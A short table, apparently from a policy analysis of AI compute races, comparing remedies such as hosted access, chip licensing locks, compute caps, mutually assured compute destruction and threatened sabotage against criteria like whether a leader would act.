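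| Remedy | The gap closes | The gain survives exit | Racing beats staying | The leader cannot answer in time | Would the leader act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments, up to a fixed ratio | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly | Probably, as it loses only sales |
| Hosted access | No | For compute | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Chips that need renewed permission | No | For compute, if the lock holds | Yes | Yes, if licences are short | Very likely |
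| Cap on training runs | Yes | No | Slightly | No, if chips accumulate | No threat involved |
| Cap on chip growth | Partly | No | Slightly | Yes | No threat involved |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | No | For compute | Yes | Yes, if it is fast | Doubtful |
| Throttling and restored controls | No | No, for chips already delivered | In a long race | Slightly | Uncertain |
| Threatened sabotage | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Doubtful until late in a race |
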